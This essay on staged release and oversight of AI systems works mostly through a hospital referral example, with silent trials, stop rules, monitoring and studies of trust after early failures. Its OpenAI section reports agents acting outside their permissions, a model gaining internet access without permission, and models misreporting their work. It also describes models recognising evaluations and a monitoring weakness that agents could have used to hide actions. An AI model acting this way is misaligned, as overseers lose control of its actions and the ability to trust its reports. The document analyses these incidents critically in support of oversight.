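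|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Sorts live referrals, but staff don't see the results | It met its targets on past referrals | How staff will react to it |
| Advice to a few trained users | Makes suggestions to four clerks, who decide | It met its targets on live referrals | How busier or less willing users will do |
| Action after approval | Books an appointment when a clerk approves | The clerks make fewer errors with it than without it, and reject most of its wrong suggestions | Whether clerks will go on reading what they approve |
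| Wider authority | Books routine appointments alone, and people check a sample | Its proposals are accurate enough before anyone corrects them, and staff can reverse a wrong booking in time | Failures too rare to have happened yet |

It helps to expand the system's use in only one way at a time. If the hospital gave the system more users and more authority in the same week and errors rose, the manager could not tell which change to reverse.

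### Silent trials

Silent trials have several names, including "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). One of the most instructive took place at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and involved infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases resolve by themselves and others need surgery, and doctors may put the child through painful tests while they wait to find out which.

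*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from an ultrasound scan which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past scans that the researchers had kept out of training. From August to December 2020 they ran it silently on 523 new scans. It classed every kidney as obstructed, and its AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

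The researchers suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, the mix of left and right kidneys was different, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs first, the AUC rose to 0.85.

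That score was weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had tried several repairs on the same scans. They therefore added those scans to the training data and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans, where the AUC was 0.91.

Even then, the AUC made the model look better than it was. At the threshold the researchers had set, the model caught 97 percent of the obstructed kidneys but cleared only 54 percent of the others, so about four in five of its warnings were false. It might still spare some children an invasive test. Kwong and colleagues also report that it caught more than 90 percent of obstructed kidneys in every group they checked, which they say supports its safety. But only six of the obstructed kidneys belonged to girls, and a model that catches all six could still miss nearly 40 percent of obstructed kidneys in girls overall.

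A manager should decide before the trial how large a fall in performance she will accept. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicted whether children with heart disease would stay longer than three days at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model was right 88 percent of the time in testing and 77.6 percent in a six-month silent trial covering 1,052 admissions. The paper describes these results as consistent, although the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12 to 22.4 percent. The researchers did not set a limit in advance, so readers can't tell whether the model passed.

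An organisation can also use a silent trial to choose settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Greater Manchester of a system that looks for 124 kinds of abnormality. The hospitals had to decide which of these should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist. For two months they ran the system silently on 13,802 X-rays requested by general practitioners (GPs), to find out how often each abnormality occurred. Two months is too short to learn which patients have cancer, so they measured detection on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer.

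If the hospitals used 18 abnormalities, the system would catch 90.8 percent of the cancers and move 10.8 percent of the GPs' X-rays up the queue. With 41, it would catch 97.3 percent but move up 37.9 percent, creating a long queue of "urgent" cases. Clinicians settled on 32, which would catch 95.9 percent and move up 21.6 percent. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the team chose and tested the 32 on the same X-rays and left out cancers where the original report had noted no abnormality. Some of the researchers also work for the suppliers.

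Nobody has set a standard for silent trials. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues published a scoping review of research on them in *Nature Health* in 2026. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review found that researchers varied widely in how they ran the trials and what they measured. Some trials used measures that were not clinically useful, and others reported the bare minimum. Melissa McCradden, a co-author, wants silent trials to become mandatory. She is not neutral, because she worked on the Toronto trial, but its results support her. Without a standard, though, a hospital could satisfy such a requirement with a trial that measured the wrong thing.

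Radiologists in Manchester never saw the system's output, so the trial could not show how they would react to it. If they knew the system had found nothing urgent in an X-ray, they might read it less carefully and miss more cancers than the trial suggests.

A silent trial is also a poor way to find out whether a system is better than the staff. In Toronto, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child had surgery. When the model and the surgeon disagreed, the trial counted the model as wrong, even if the surgeon had made the mistake.

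### From advice to acting alone

Once a few people can see the output, the manager can run a joint test in live work. Volunteers tend to be keen and attentive, so the test should include someone who doubts the system and someone who works the busiest shift.

This stage also shows whether users want the system's help. In a separate pilot at Great Ormond Street, Rigny and colleagues showed intensive care doctors three similar past patients for each of 25 cases. The doctors rated the usefulness of these matches at 4.23 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.41 two weeks later. Technical scores of how closely the patients matched could not have revealed this lukewarm response.

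At the approval stage, fewer errors reach patients than the system makes, because the clerks correct some of them. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 bookings, 30 of them wrong, and the clerks correct 27. Three wrong bookings reach patients, or 0.3 percent. If the manager took this for the system's own error rate and let it book alone, errors reaching patients would rise tenfold, to 3 percent. She needs a record of every proposal as the system made it. She also needs a second person to check some of the approved bookings, since the clerks correct only the errors they notice.

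She can extend the system's authority to some types of referral before others. If its proposals meet the target for routine eye tests but not for suspected cancer, it can book the eye tests without approval while clerks keep approving the rest.

### Working out a stop rule

A stop rule is a limit, set in advance, at which the organisation suspends or withdraws the system. Suppose the hospital can accept serious errors, such as marking an urgent referral as routine, in 1 percent of cases. It could suspend the system if reviewers find six or more serious errors in 200 cases. If the true error rate is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of this is

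1 − Σ C(200, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 5.

Here is how often that rule, and a stricter one, would suspend the system:

| True rate of serious errors | Suspended at six or more | Suspended at four or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (acceptable) | 1.6 percent | 14 percent |
| 2 percent | 21 percent | 57 percent |
| 3 percent | 56 percent | 85 percent |
| 5 percent | 94 percent | 99 percent |

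Suspending at six rarely stops an acceptable system and nearly always stops one that is five times as bad as the acceptable limit, but it usually misses one that is twice as bad. The stricter rule catches more of the systems that are twice as bad, though it also suspends an acceptable system one time in seven. If the fallback works well, an unnecessary suspension does little harm, and the manager should choose the stricter rule.

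Staff can suspend the system at the sixth serious error instead of waiting for all 200 cases, and the chances in the table stay the same. If the true rate of serious errors is 5 percent, the sixth would come after 120 cases on average.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If reviewers examine 200 new cases every month, the six-error rule has an 18 percent chance of suspending a system with an acceptable error rate at least once in a year. The manager can accept this risk if she expects it, but otherwise she may conclude after the first false alarm that the rule is useless.

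Missed errors are more dangerous. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, a true rate of 5 percent looks like 2.5 percent, and the chance that they find the six errors in 200 that trigger the rule falls from 94 to 38 percent. This is another reason for reviewers to decide some cases before they see the system's answer.

Staying within the stop rule is not enough to justify giving a system more authority. Five serious errors in 200 cases would not trigger the six-error rule, but that is a serious error rate of 2.5 percent. Before the hospital lets the system book alone, it should require the stronger evidence needed for a 1 percent limit, which is about 300 cases with no serious error or 475 with one.

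Some events should stop the system the first time they happen, whatever its average performance. These include a patient's death that the system may have contributed to, an action outside the system's authority, and the loss of the log that records what it did.

The rule should also specify who can restart the system and what they must see first. Otherwise a manager with a growing backlog can suspend it and restart it the next day with nothing changed. At a minimum, somebody should have found the cause and tested the repair on new cases, as the researchers in Toronto did. The system should then return with only a few users.

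### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the hospital still needs to check the system, because its reliability can fall even if nobody has changed it. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs, or how hospitals oversee it, after development. Few of these monitored a system in live use, and most came from rich countries, so there is little direct evidence about which kinds of monitoring work. The studies are more helpful for learning what can mislead the people who monitor a system.

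Averages can hide a serious problem. One study that El Arab and colleagues reviewed found that the data had changed in clinically important ways while overall performance hardly moved. Suppose the hospital's system gets 3 percent of referrals wrong. Then a new clinic starts sending 5 percent of all referrals, and the system gets 20 percent of those wrong. The overall error rate rises only to 3.85 percent, which could be mistaken for chance. The manager would notice the problem much sooner if she saw each clinic's error rate separately.

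A successful system can also look as if it is failing. Suppose software on a ward flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Nurses treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 60 from deteriorating. In the records, 30 alarms now look correct and 70 look false. Retraining the software on these records would teach it to ignore patients like the 30 it helped. Reviewers can avoid this by asking whether each alarm was reasonable when it went off, not whether the patient later got worse.

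The outcome of a case may take months to appear, so it also helps to watch for early signs of change. One team in the review tracked the number of admissions and the mix of patients alongside the model's performance. If the patients have changed, someone can check whether the system still works for them before errors accumulate.

Reviewing a sample can miss rare and strange failures, so staff also need an easy way to report incidents, including errors they caught in time. A useful report records the system's version, its input and output, and what the person did next. With these details, an investigator can tell whether the person had any chance of catching the error. One study in the review documented a probable case of over-reliance. An investigator could not distinguish such a case from an ordinary mistake if the report recorded only the wrong result.

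The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it also rises when staff become more willing to report. The stop rule should therefore count errors in the reviewed sample, but a single report of severe harm should be enough to start an investigation.

### Which updates require going back a stage

A change can undermine the evidence from an earlier stage, even if the system has been working well. The hospital should return to the earliest stage whose evidence is now in doubt:

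| What changes | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| More clerks with the same job and training | No need to go back, but review more cases at first |
| How the screen presents the suggestions | Advice to a few users, because people may react differently |
| The model, even if its job stays the same | A silent trial beside the old version |
| The records system, file format or equipment that supplies the data | A silent trial |
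| The hospital or department | A silent trial there, then a few users there |
| What the system can do, such as writing to patients | A silent trial of the new function, with drafts that nobody sends |

The restart doesn't have to take long. The hospital can run a new model on last month's referrals in an afternoon and then silently on live ones for a week or two. It can keep using the old version in the meantime if the supplier gives notice of updates and doesn't switch the old version off immediately. The hospital should put both conditions in the contract.

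The fourth case is the easiest to miss. Most people would not call a difference in file format, like the one that made the Toronto model fail, an update, and an IT department could introduce such a difference without telling the model's users.

### OpenAI's pauses and its withheld model

An agent is harder to test silently than a model that sorts referrals, because each step it takes depends on what its earlier steps changed. Testers have to let it act in an isolated copy of the workplace and test whether the isolation holds. AI laboratories then usually give the agent to a limited number of their own staff.

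OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the staged release of a model built to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and it sometimes acted outside its permissions. For example, it published results on a public site although it had been instructed to post them only inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

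OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long jobs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. A reviewer who checks actions one at a time may approve each one and still miss where they are leading.

Before giving some staff access again, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access.

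OpenAI did well to limit the first release and to stop when it went wrong, but its evidence for restarting is thin. The post gives no counts, OpenAI judged the severity of the incidents itself, and it tested the safeguards on the same incidents that had prompted them. The Toronto researchers were in a similar position before their second silent trial. The post mentions no limit set in advance for when to pause, so the decision seems to have rested on someone's judgement at the time.

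Later findings make it unclear how much OpenAI's monitoring misses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some or all of that activity may have involved other models, but since OpenAI found so much of it only in retrospect, it should be cautious about treating a few weeks without detected problems as proof of safety.

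Some of OpenAI's limits apply to what a model can do rather than how often it makes errors. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach such a threshold without making any errors, so a limit on errors cannot replace a limit on capabilities.

Later in September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access without permission. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of its response. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their isolated environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October with tighter limits on internet access. Such escape attempts are a stronger test than a replay because the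 agents can find new problems as well as repeat old ones. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a harder route may still exist.

In the same month, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI withheld the model because of safety concerns from internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

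OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that some of GPT-6.1's safety results were worse than those of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, although Astra had kept to more of its restrictions than an earlier model. A customer who had tested GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong to assume that the next version would be at least as safe.

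On 17 November, OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model called Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before widening Astra's use among its staff, the company tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can halt them.

According to the same article, both new models more often leave out obstacles they met when they describe their work, and OpenAI is investigating why. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, so releasing GPT-6.2 is consistent with that decision only if GPT-6.2 reports its work better or the new safeguards make up for the problem. An organisation that wants to field GPT-6.2 should ask OpenAI for comparable figures for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, and meanwhile check the agent's reports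 against a log of what it did.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was evaluating it. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good results from the early stages are weaker evidence of how it will behave at work. The organisation then has to rely more on monitoring after release and expand the agent's authority more slowly.

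## What an early failure does to the team's trust

A staged release limits the harm from an early failure, but the people who saw the failure still have to decide how far to follow the system afterwards. A hospital may repair the fault and restart within a week, then find that its clerks now reject good suggestions or have gone back to approving everything. Asking the clerks how much they trust the system may not show which has happened, because trust and reliance can differ. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, warns that people report more trust in a robot than they show when they have something to lose, so an experiment on stated trust can't show what people will do.

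### Early errors and people who can recognise them

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a name that supposedly came from an AI classifier. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. About half had studied entomology at university for at least a year, while the rest knew little or nothing about it. The researchers analysed results from 111 people, who rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

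The order made no significant difference to the novices. They trusted the classifier throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't recognise its mistakes. Among the trained participants, those who saw the errors first reported much lower average trust than those who saw them last. Only 8 of the 27 who saw the errors first said their trust had risen when the classifier began to get everything right, while 11 said they had never trusted it and 5 said their trust had fallen. One participant noticed the improvement but had found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous".

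A classifier that is wrong more than half the time deserves little trust, so these people were right to be suspicious at first, but they gave too little weight to the 19 correct names that followed. The effect also depended on the measure, since the difference between the two orders fell just short of statistical significance on a longer trust questionnaire at the end. Nourani and colleagues did not measure reliance, so we don't know whether the distrustful participants would have ignored a correct name in real work.

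If the result carries over to a hospital, an early failure will reduce trust most among the experienced clerks, whom the hospital most needs to catch errors. Satisfaction among novices would not be reassuring, because they may not have noticed anything wrong.

Research on robots also suggests that early unreliability affects trust more than later unreliability does. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, attribute this finding to Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013). In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai's team also argued that asking about trust only after a task misses how it changes during the task. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that when the robot became less reliable, people changed how often and when they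 switched it between levels of autonomy. Their trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance, so a low trust rating may partly mean that an operator thinks she did badly.

### Recovery after a poor start

Tolmeijer and colleagues followed people for longer and measured both trust and reliance. In three sessions over a week, 201 participants searched a housing website for the one home out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They did two searches per session and could ask an AI system for a suggestion, which they could check before submitting. Within each session, the system's advice was either always right or always wrong. The researchers divided participants among all eight possible sequences of right and wrong sessions.

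Participants who had two good sessions and one bad one reported about the same average trust, whichever session was bad. When the bad session came first, trust rose after the second session and again after the third. But participants who had only one good session reported more trust on average if it came first than if it came last. Trust could therefore recover from a poor start, as long as enough good advice followed.

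The paper's percentages also make it possible to work out how many people submitted the system's correct suggestion in the last session:

| Advice in the three sessions | Followed it in the first search of session three | Followed it in the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad, good | 10 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Bad, good, good | 9 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| Good, bad, good | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Good, good, good | 16 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

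At first, 39 percent of people who had received bad advice at some point relied on the system, compared with 62 percent of those who never had. By the next search, the 39 percent had risen to 50 percent. The groups are small, so some of this may be chance, but the drop in reliance looks more temporary than lasting. It also did little harm, because people who ignored the system could still find the right home themselves. Recovery would probably be slower if people couldn't check a suggestion before following it.

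### Confidently wrong answers

An error damages trust more when the system seemed sure of its answer. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence figure from a simulated AI. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result. The questions had invented premises, so participants could rely only on the confidence figure.

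Normally the AI was right 70 percent of the time, and its confidence was higher when it was right. One group saw only these normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones given with 70 to 100 percent confidence, then 45 more normal ones. In the main comparison, the second group bet less on average than the first (5 cents rather than 7), and a smaller share of their judgements were right (78 percent rather than 89 percent).

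The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. These are the results for the last 20 questions, long after the errors had stopped:

| Confident errors seen earlier | Average bet | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92 percent |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88 percent |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82 percent |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90 percent |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86 percent |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84 percent |

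A single confident error had no significant effect on bets. Five had about as much effect as nine, so the first five did most of the damage.

The row for five errors is the clearest case of lasting damage. Given how the AI set its confidence, someone who had fully learned the pattern would judge about 91 percent of the normal answers correctly. These participants reached 90 percent, so they had relearned when to believe the AI, but they still bet 1.5 cents less than people who had seen no confident errors. This caution only reduced their earnings, because gains and losses were equal and anyone who is right nine times in ten earns the most by betting the full 10 cents.

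Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bet as a stand-in for trust, but it measures how well people think they can tell whether the system is right, which isn't quite the same as trust or reliance. For example, a participant who was sure that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents on that. People's confidence in their ability to judge the system may matter more to a team than whether they like it.

Correct answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites research on human advisers suggesting that a mistake is especially damaging when it implies that the adviser doesn't know her own limits, which may explain why overconfidence is worse. An AI agent that leaves obstacles out of its reports, as OpenAI's newest models more often do, is likely to make mistakes that give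 this impression.

In the game, the loss of confidence also spread from one type of question to the other. When all the confident errors were in mathematics questions, people also bet less on trivia questions, and confident errors in trivia likewise reduced bets on mathematics. In both cases, bets fell more on the type of question that had the errors. The hospital's clerks might similarly become wary of the system's eye-test bookings because it had misjudged cancer referrals.

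### When trust holds or returns

People's trust in a system can largely recover even while it keeps making mistakes. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson, 2024), a robot wiped shaving cream off the legs of ten younger adults, nine times each. The first three attempts went well, and the researchers planted three errors among the other six. Trust fell after the first errors but had almost returned to its original level by the end, even though the errors continued.

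The same people did not regain their trust in a feeding robot. Wald and colleagues suggest that its errors may have seemed more severe. This is plausible, since in one of them the robot flung food at the participant. Nine older adults who used the feeding robot showed no significant change in trust. Only four reported seeing an error, and they mostly judged the robot on other grounds, such as whether it would replace human company.

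The study had too few participants to show how common such recoveries are, the difference between the age groups wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers used only questionnaires. But the older adults' responses suggest that steady trust isn't always a good sign. Like Nourani's novices, some of them kept their trust because they had missed the failure, and people who miss a failure won't correct it.

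### The danger of a faultless start

A system that starts well can lead people to stop checking it. Tolmeijer's experiment contains a test of this, though the researchers did not present it that way. In the second session, two days after the first, 98 people got bad advice, 50 of them after a good first session and 48 after a bad one. The paper's percentages imply that people whose first session was good submitted the system's wrong suggestion in 27 of their 100 searches, about six times the rate of those whose first session was bad (4 of 96).

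People who had two good sessions before the advice turned bad accepted the bad advice in only 4 of 50 searches, so the effect did not simply grow with more success. By the third session everyone had more practice, and participants found the right home in 92 percent of searches overall, so they may have been better at spotting a bad suggestion. At work, people who rely on a system tend to get less practice doing the job themselves, so the hospital shouldn't count on practice to protect against bad advice.

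A good start might reduce the damage that the first failure does to trust, rather than increase it. Suppose a clerk thinks the system is either good and errs in 2 percent of cases, or bad and errs in 20 percent, and at first she considers both equally likely. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, and each error divides them by 10. After 20 correct answers she should be 98 percent sure that the system is good, and one error should reduce that only to 85 percent. If the system's first answer is an error, she should be only 9 percent sure.

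This assumes that she expects a good system to make some mistakes. If the error-free start has convinced her that it never makes any, she may overreact to the first one. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found that trust fell significantly after a robot guide failed once.

The hospital can reduce both dangers by showing clerks some of the system's mistakes before they use it. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing new users both correct and wrong outputs at the beginning, with explanations of the errors for novices. The silent trial will have produced real examples that harmed nobody. Seeing these examples would lead experienced clerks to expect some errors and teach new ones what an error looks like.

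### What different repairs restore

After a failure, somebody usually tries to restore trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists apology, explanation, denial and promise among the strategies robot designers use. An organisation can also show people that the system's errors are being corrected, or wait for good performance to restore their trust. Since more trust by itself also means more over-reliance, a good repair has to help people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

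An apology may persuade the clerks that the hospital takes the failure seriously and make them more willing to report the next one. But they won't learn from it which of the system's suggestions to accept from now on. If the apology comes from the manager who chose the system, it at least comes from someone with the power to make changes.

An explanation is more useful if it tells people where the system is likely to fail again, for example, "It misreads scanned letters from the new clinic." Kim and colleagues cite 2003 research by Dzindolet and others, which found that telling people about an aid's limitations and the kinds of errors it makes helped them avoid relying on it too much or too little.

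A general account of how the model works may do much less. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, had 1,511 people predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants made a first prediction, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

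weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction).

Someone who changes their estimate from 40 to 50 percent after seeing the AI's prediction of 60 percent has given its advice a weight of 0.5. Explaining which factors the model used did not reliably increase this weight. Showing participants what each couple had decided increased it, but the participants' predictions hardly improved.

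Seeing the results also had a drawback. When people had followed the AI's advice and it turned out to be worse than their own first guess, they relied on the AI less in later cases and often moved away from its advice. A hospital that shows clerks the outcome of each case should therefore also show them the system's record over many cases, so that they don't give one bad result too much weight.

Visibly correcting a teammate's mistake can protect the outcome without restoring trust in that teammate. Kim and colleagues had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser failed to notice an invalid course, and in some of those an AI assistant caught the mistake. Every student ended up with a valid schedule. Students still trusted the adviser less if she had made a mistake, and were less willing to use her again. They did not trust the AI more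 for correcting the mistake, and the correction did not significantly reduce the loss of trust in the adviser.

The human made the mistake in that experiment, so it is only indirect evidence about correcting an AI system. But the result matters to a clinician whose patient watches software correct her. The patient may trust her less even when the team has worked exactly as intended, and the clinician may then prefer to leave the software off.

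A promise that the fault is fixed restores trust only as long as people believe it. Suppose the announcement makes the clerk 80 percent sure that the system is now the good one with a 2 percent error rate. If she then sees another error, that should fall to 29 percent. The next announcement should also persuade her less, because the last one now looks mistaken. Apologies and explanations also lose their effect, since each new failure suggests that nobody had understood the last one. An organisation should therefore test the repair before it promises anything, and then say exactly what it tested.

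A run of good performance repairs trust most convincingly, because it gives people evidence about the system itself. In Tolmeijer's experiment it restored trust, but in Dhuliawala's it restored people's judgement and not their willingness to bet. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko, in which later corrections repaired only part of the trust lost after an obvious error. Even someone who reasons perfectly should regain trust more slowly than they lose it. In the clerk's case, it takes 12 correct answers to offset one error.

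### How far the laboratory results carry over

Most of these experiments were short and had little at stake. Dhuliawala's participants spent an average of 6.7 minutes on the game, risked a few cents at a time, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. A clinician may learn months later, or never, whether a prediction was right, so trust could fall and recover more slowly. Dhuliawala and colleagues add that longer gaps between uses might dampen strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

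The systems were also simpler than the ones organisations now field. Nourani's classifier and Dhuliawala's AI were simulations that produced one answer at a time. A language model may write a page in which one sentence is wrong, so people can disagree about whether it has failed. Even Kim's experiment, the most recent, was a simulation in which participants judged a human adviser and an AI after a single interaction.

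People in real teams also talk to each other. If one clerk finds a serious error, her colleagues will hear about it and may change how they work without having seen a failure themselves. Hearing about the error could help them if they learn what to look for, or it could lead them to conclude from one unusual case that the system is useless. An experiment on isolated individuals can't measure these effects.

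The direction of the main effects is therefore more dependable than their size. Early, confident errors will probably hurt trust among people who recognise them, and a good start will probably lead people to check the system less. But the 12 correct answers and the 1.5 cents are not a sound basis for predicting how long a hospital team will take to recover.

### Telling damage from learning

Less trust after a failure is correct learning if people reject more of the system's wrong outputs, and damage if they mostly reject right ones. Suppose the hospital's system gets 40 of 1,000 referrals wrong. When clerks reject a suggestion they sort the referral themselves, and get 5 percent of those wrong. Before the failure, they accepted 95 percent of the right suggestions and 70 percent of the wrong ones. The failure could change this in very different ways:

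| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Errors per 1,000 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 95 percent | 70 percent | 31 |
| After it, if clerks learn what to check | 90 percent | 30 percent | 18 |
| After it, if clerks become wary of everything | 50 percent | 65 percent | 51 |

A survey might show the same fall in trust in the last two cases. In the first, a manager who reassured the clerks would risk undoing the best result of the failure. In the second, the team makes more errors than the clerks would alone, so the manager needs to act. She could show the clerks the kinds of referral the system gets right and let them check its suggestions against outcomes they already know.

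A fall in overall acceptance could mean either. She can tell which has happened by looking separately at the right and wrong suggestions in the log and the independently checked sample that she has kept since the approval stage.

What a team correctly learns about a system can also go out of date. If the supplier has fixed the fault, clerks who still check every scanned letter are spending time on a problem that no longer exists. That is a much smaller problem than the one they had before, and the manager can wait until the repaired version has worked well on new cases before she asks them to stop.

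## Whether early failures slow later adoption

If a clerk keeps checking a system after it has been repaired, the hospital loses a little time. Critics of early fielding usually fear a larger loss, arguing that a failed release puts people off the technology itself, so a better version is adopted years late or never.

The earlier hospital calculation shows how long such a delay would have to be to matter. A good system prevents 100 errors a year. If the manager thinks the system has a 0.8 probability of being good, fielding it reversibly is only slightly better than testing it first, and the advantage disappears if a failure would delay the next good system by three months. At a probability of 0.95, the delay would have to be four years.

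### People who abandon an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. The task was to predict either how well business students would do or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, and a statistical model made the same predictions. In four of the experiments, each participant first saw the results of the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's forecasts would determine their bonus.

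The model was more accurate in every experiment. People's forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 percent more for the airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, while seeing a person's mistakes did not make them significantly less likely to choose the person. Most participants who saw both perform saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments, even those who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its results.

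Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the model's forecasts of a student's rank were wrong by about 23 percentiles on average, and people who had not seen this may have expected better. The participants' mistake was to prefer a human forecaster who was less accurate. They also had to choose either the model or the person for all their remaining forecasts. At work, a clerk can accept one suggestion and reject the next, so the experiments may exaggerate how completely people abandon a system.

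In a newer experiment with a less drastic choice, people reacted more mildly to errors, bidding less for a worse tool rather than giving it up. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If the tool had kept to its earlier success rate, the expected reward would have been 20 cents lower after five errors than after one (25 cents instead of 45), but bids were only 6 cents lower. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so their bids also reflected how well they thought they could do that.

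It is less clear whether foolish-looking errors do more damage. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people inferred too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy tasks to do more damage, but bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

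### Letting people adjust the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts. In their first experiment, only 32 percent of participants chose a model whose forecasts they could not change, but 76 percent chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In another experiment, 47 percent chose the fixed model and 68 percent chose one they could adjust by just 2 percentiles.

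Those participants knew the model's average error but had not yet seen it fail. The last experiment tested how 818 people chose after seeing it fail. Everyone used the model for ten forecasts, learned how inaccurate the results were and chose a method for the next ten. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30 percent chose to follow the model without changes, compared with 12 percent of those who had had to accept them unchanged. In every group, the most common choice was to use the model and adjust its forecasts.

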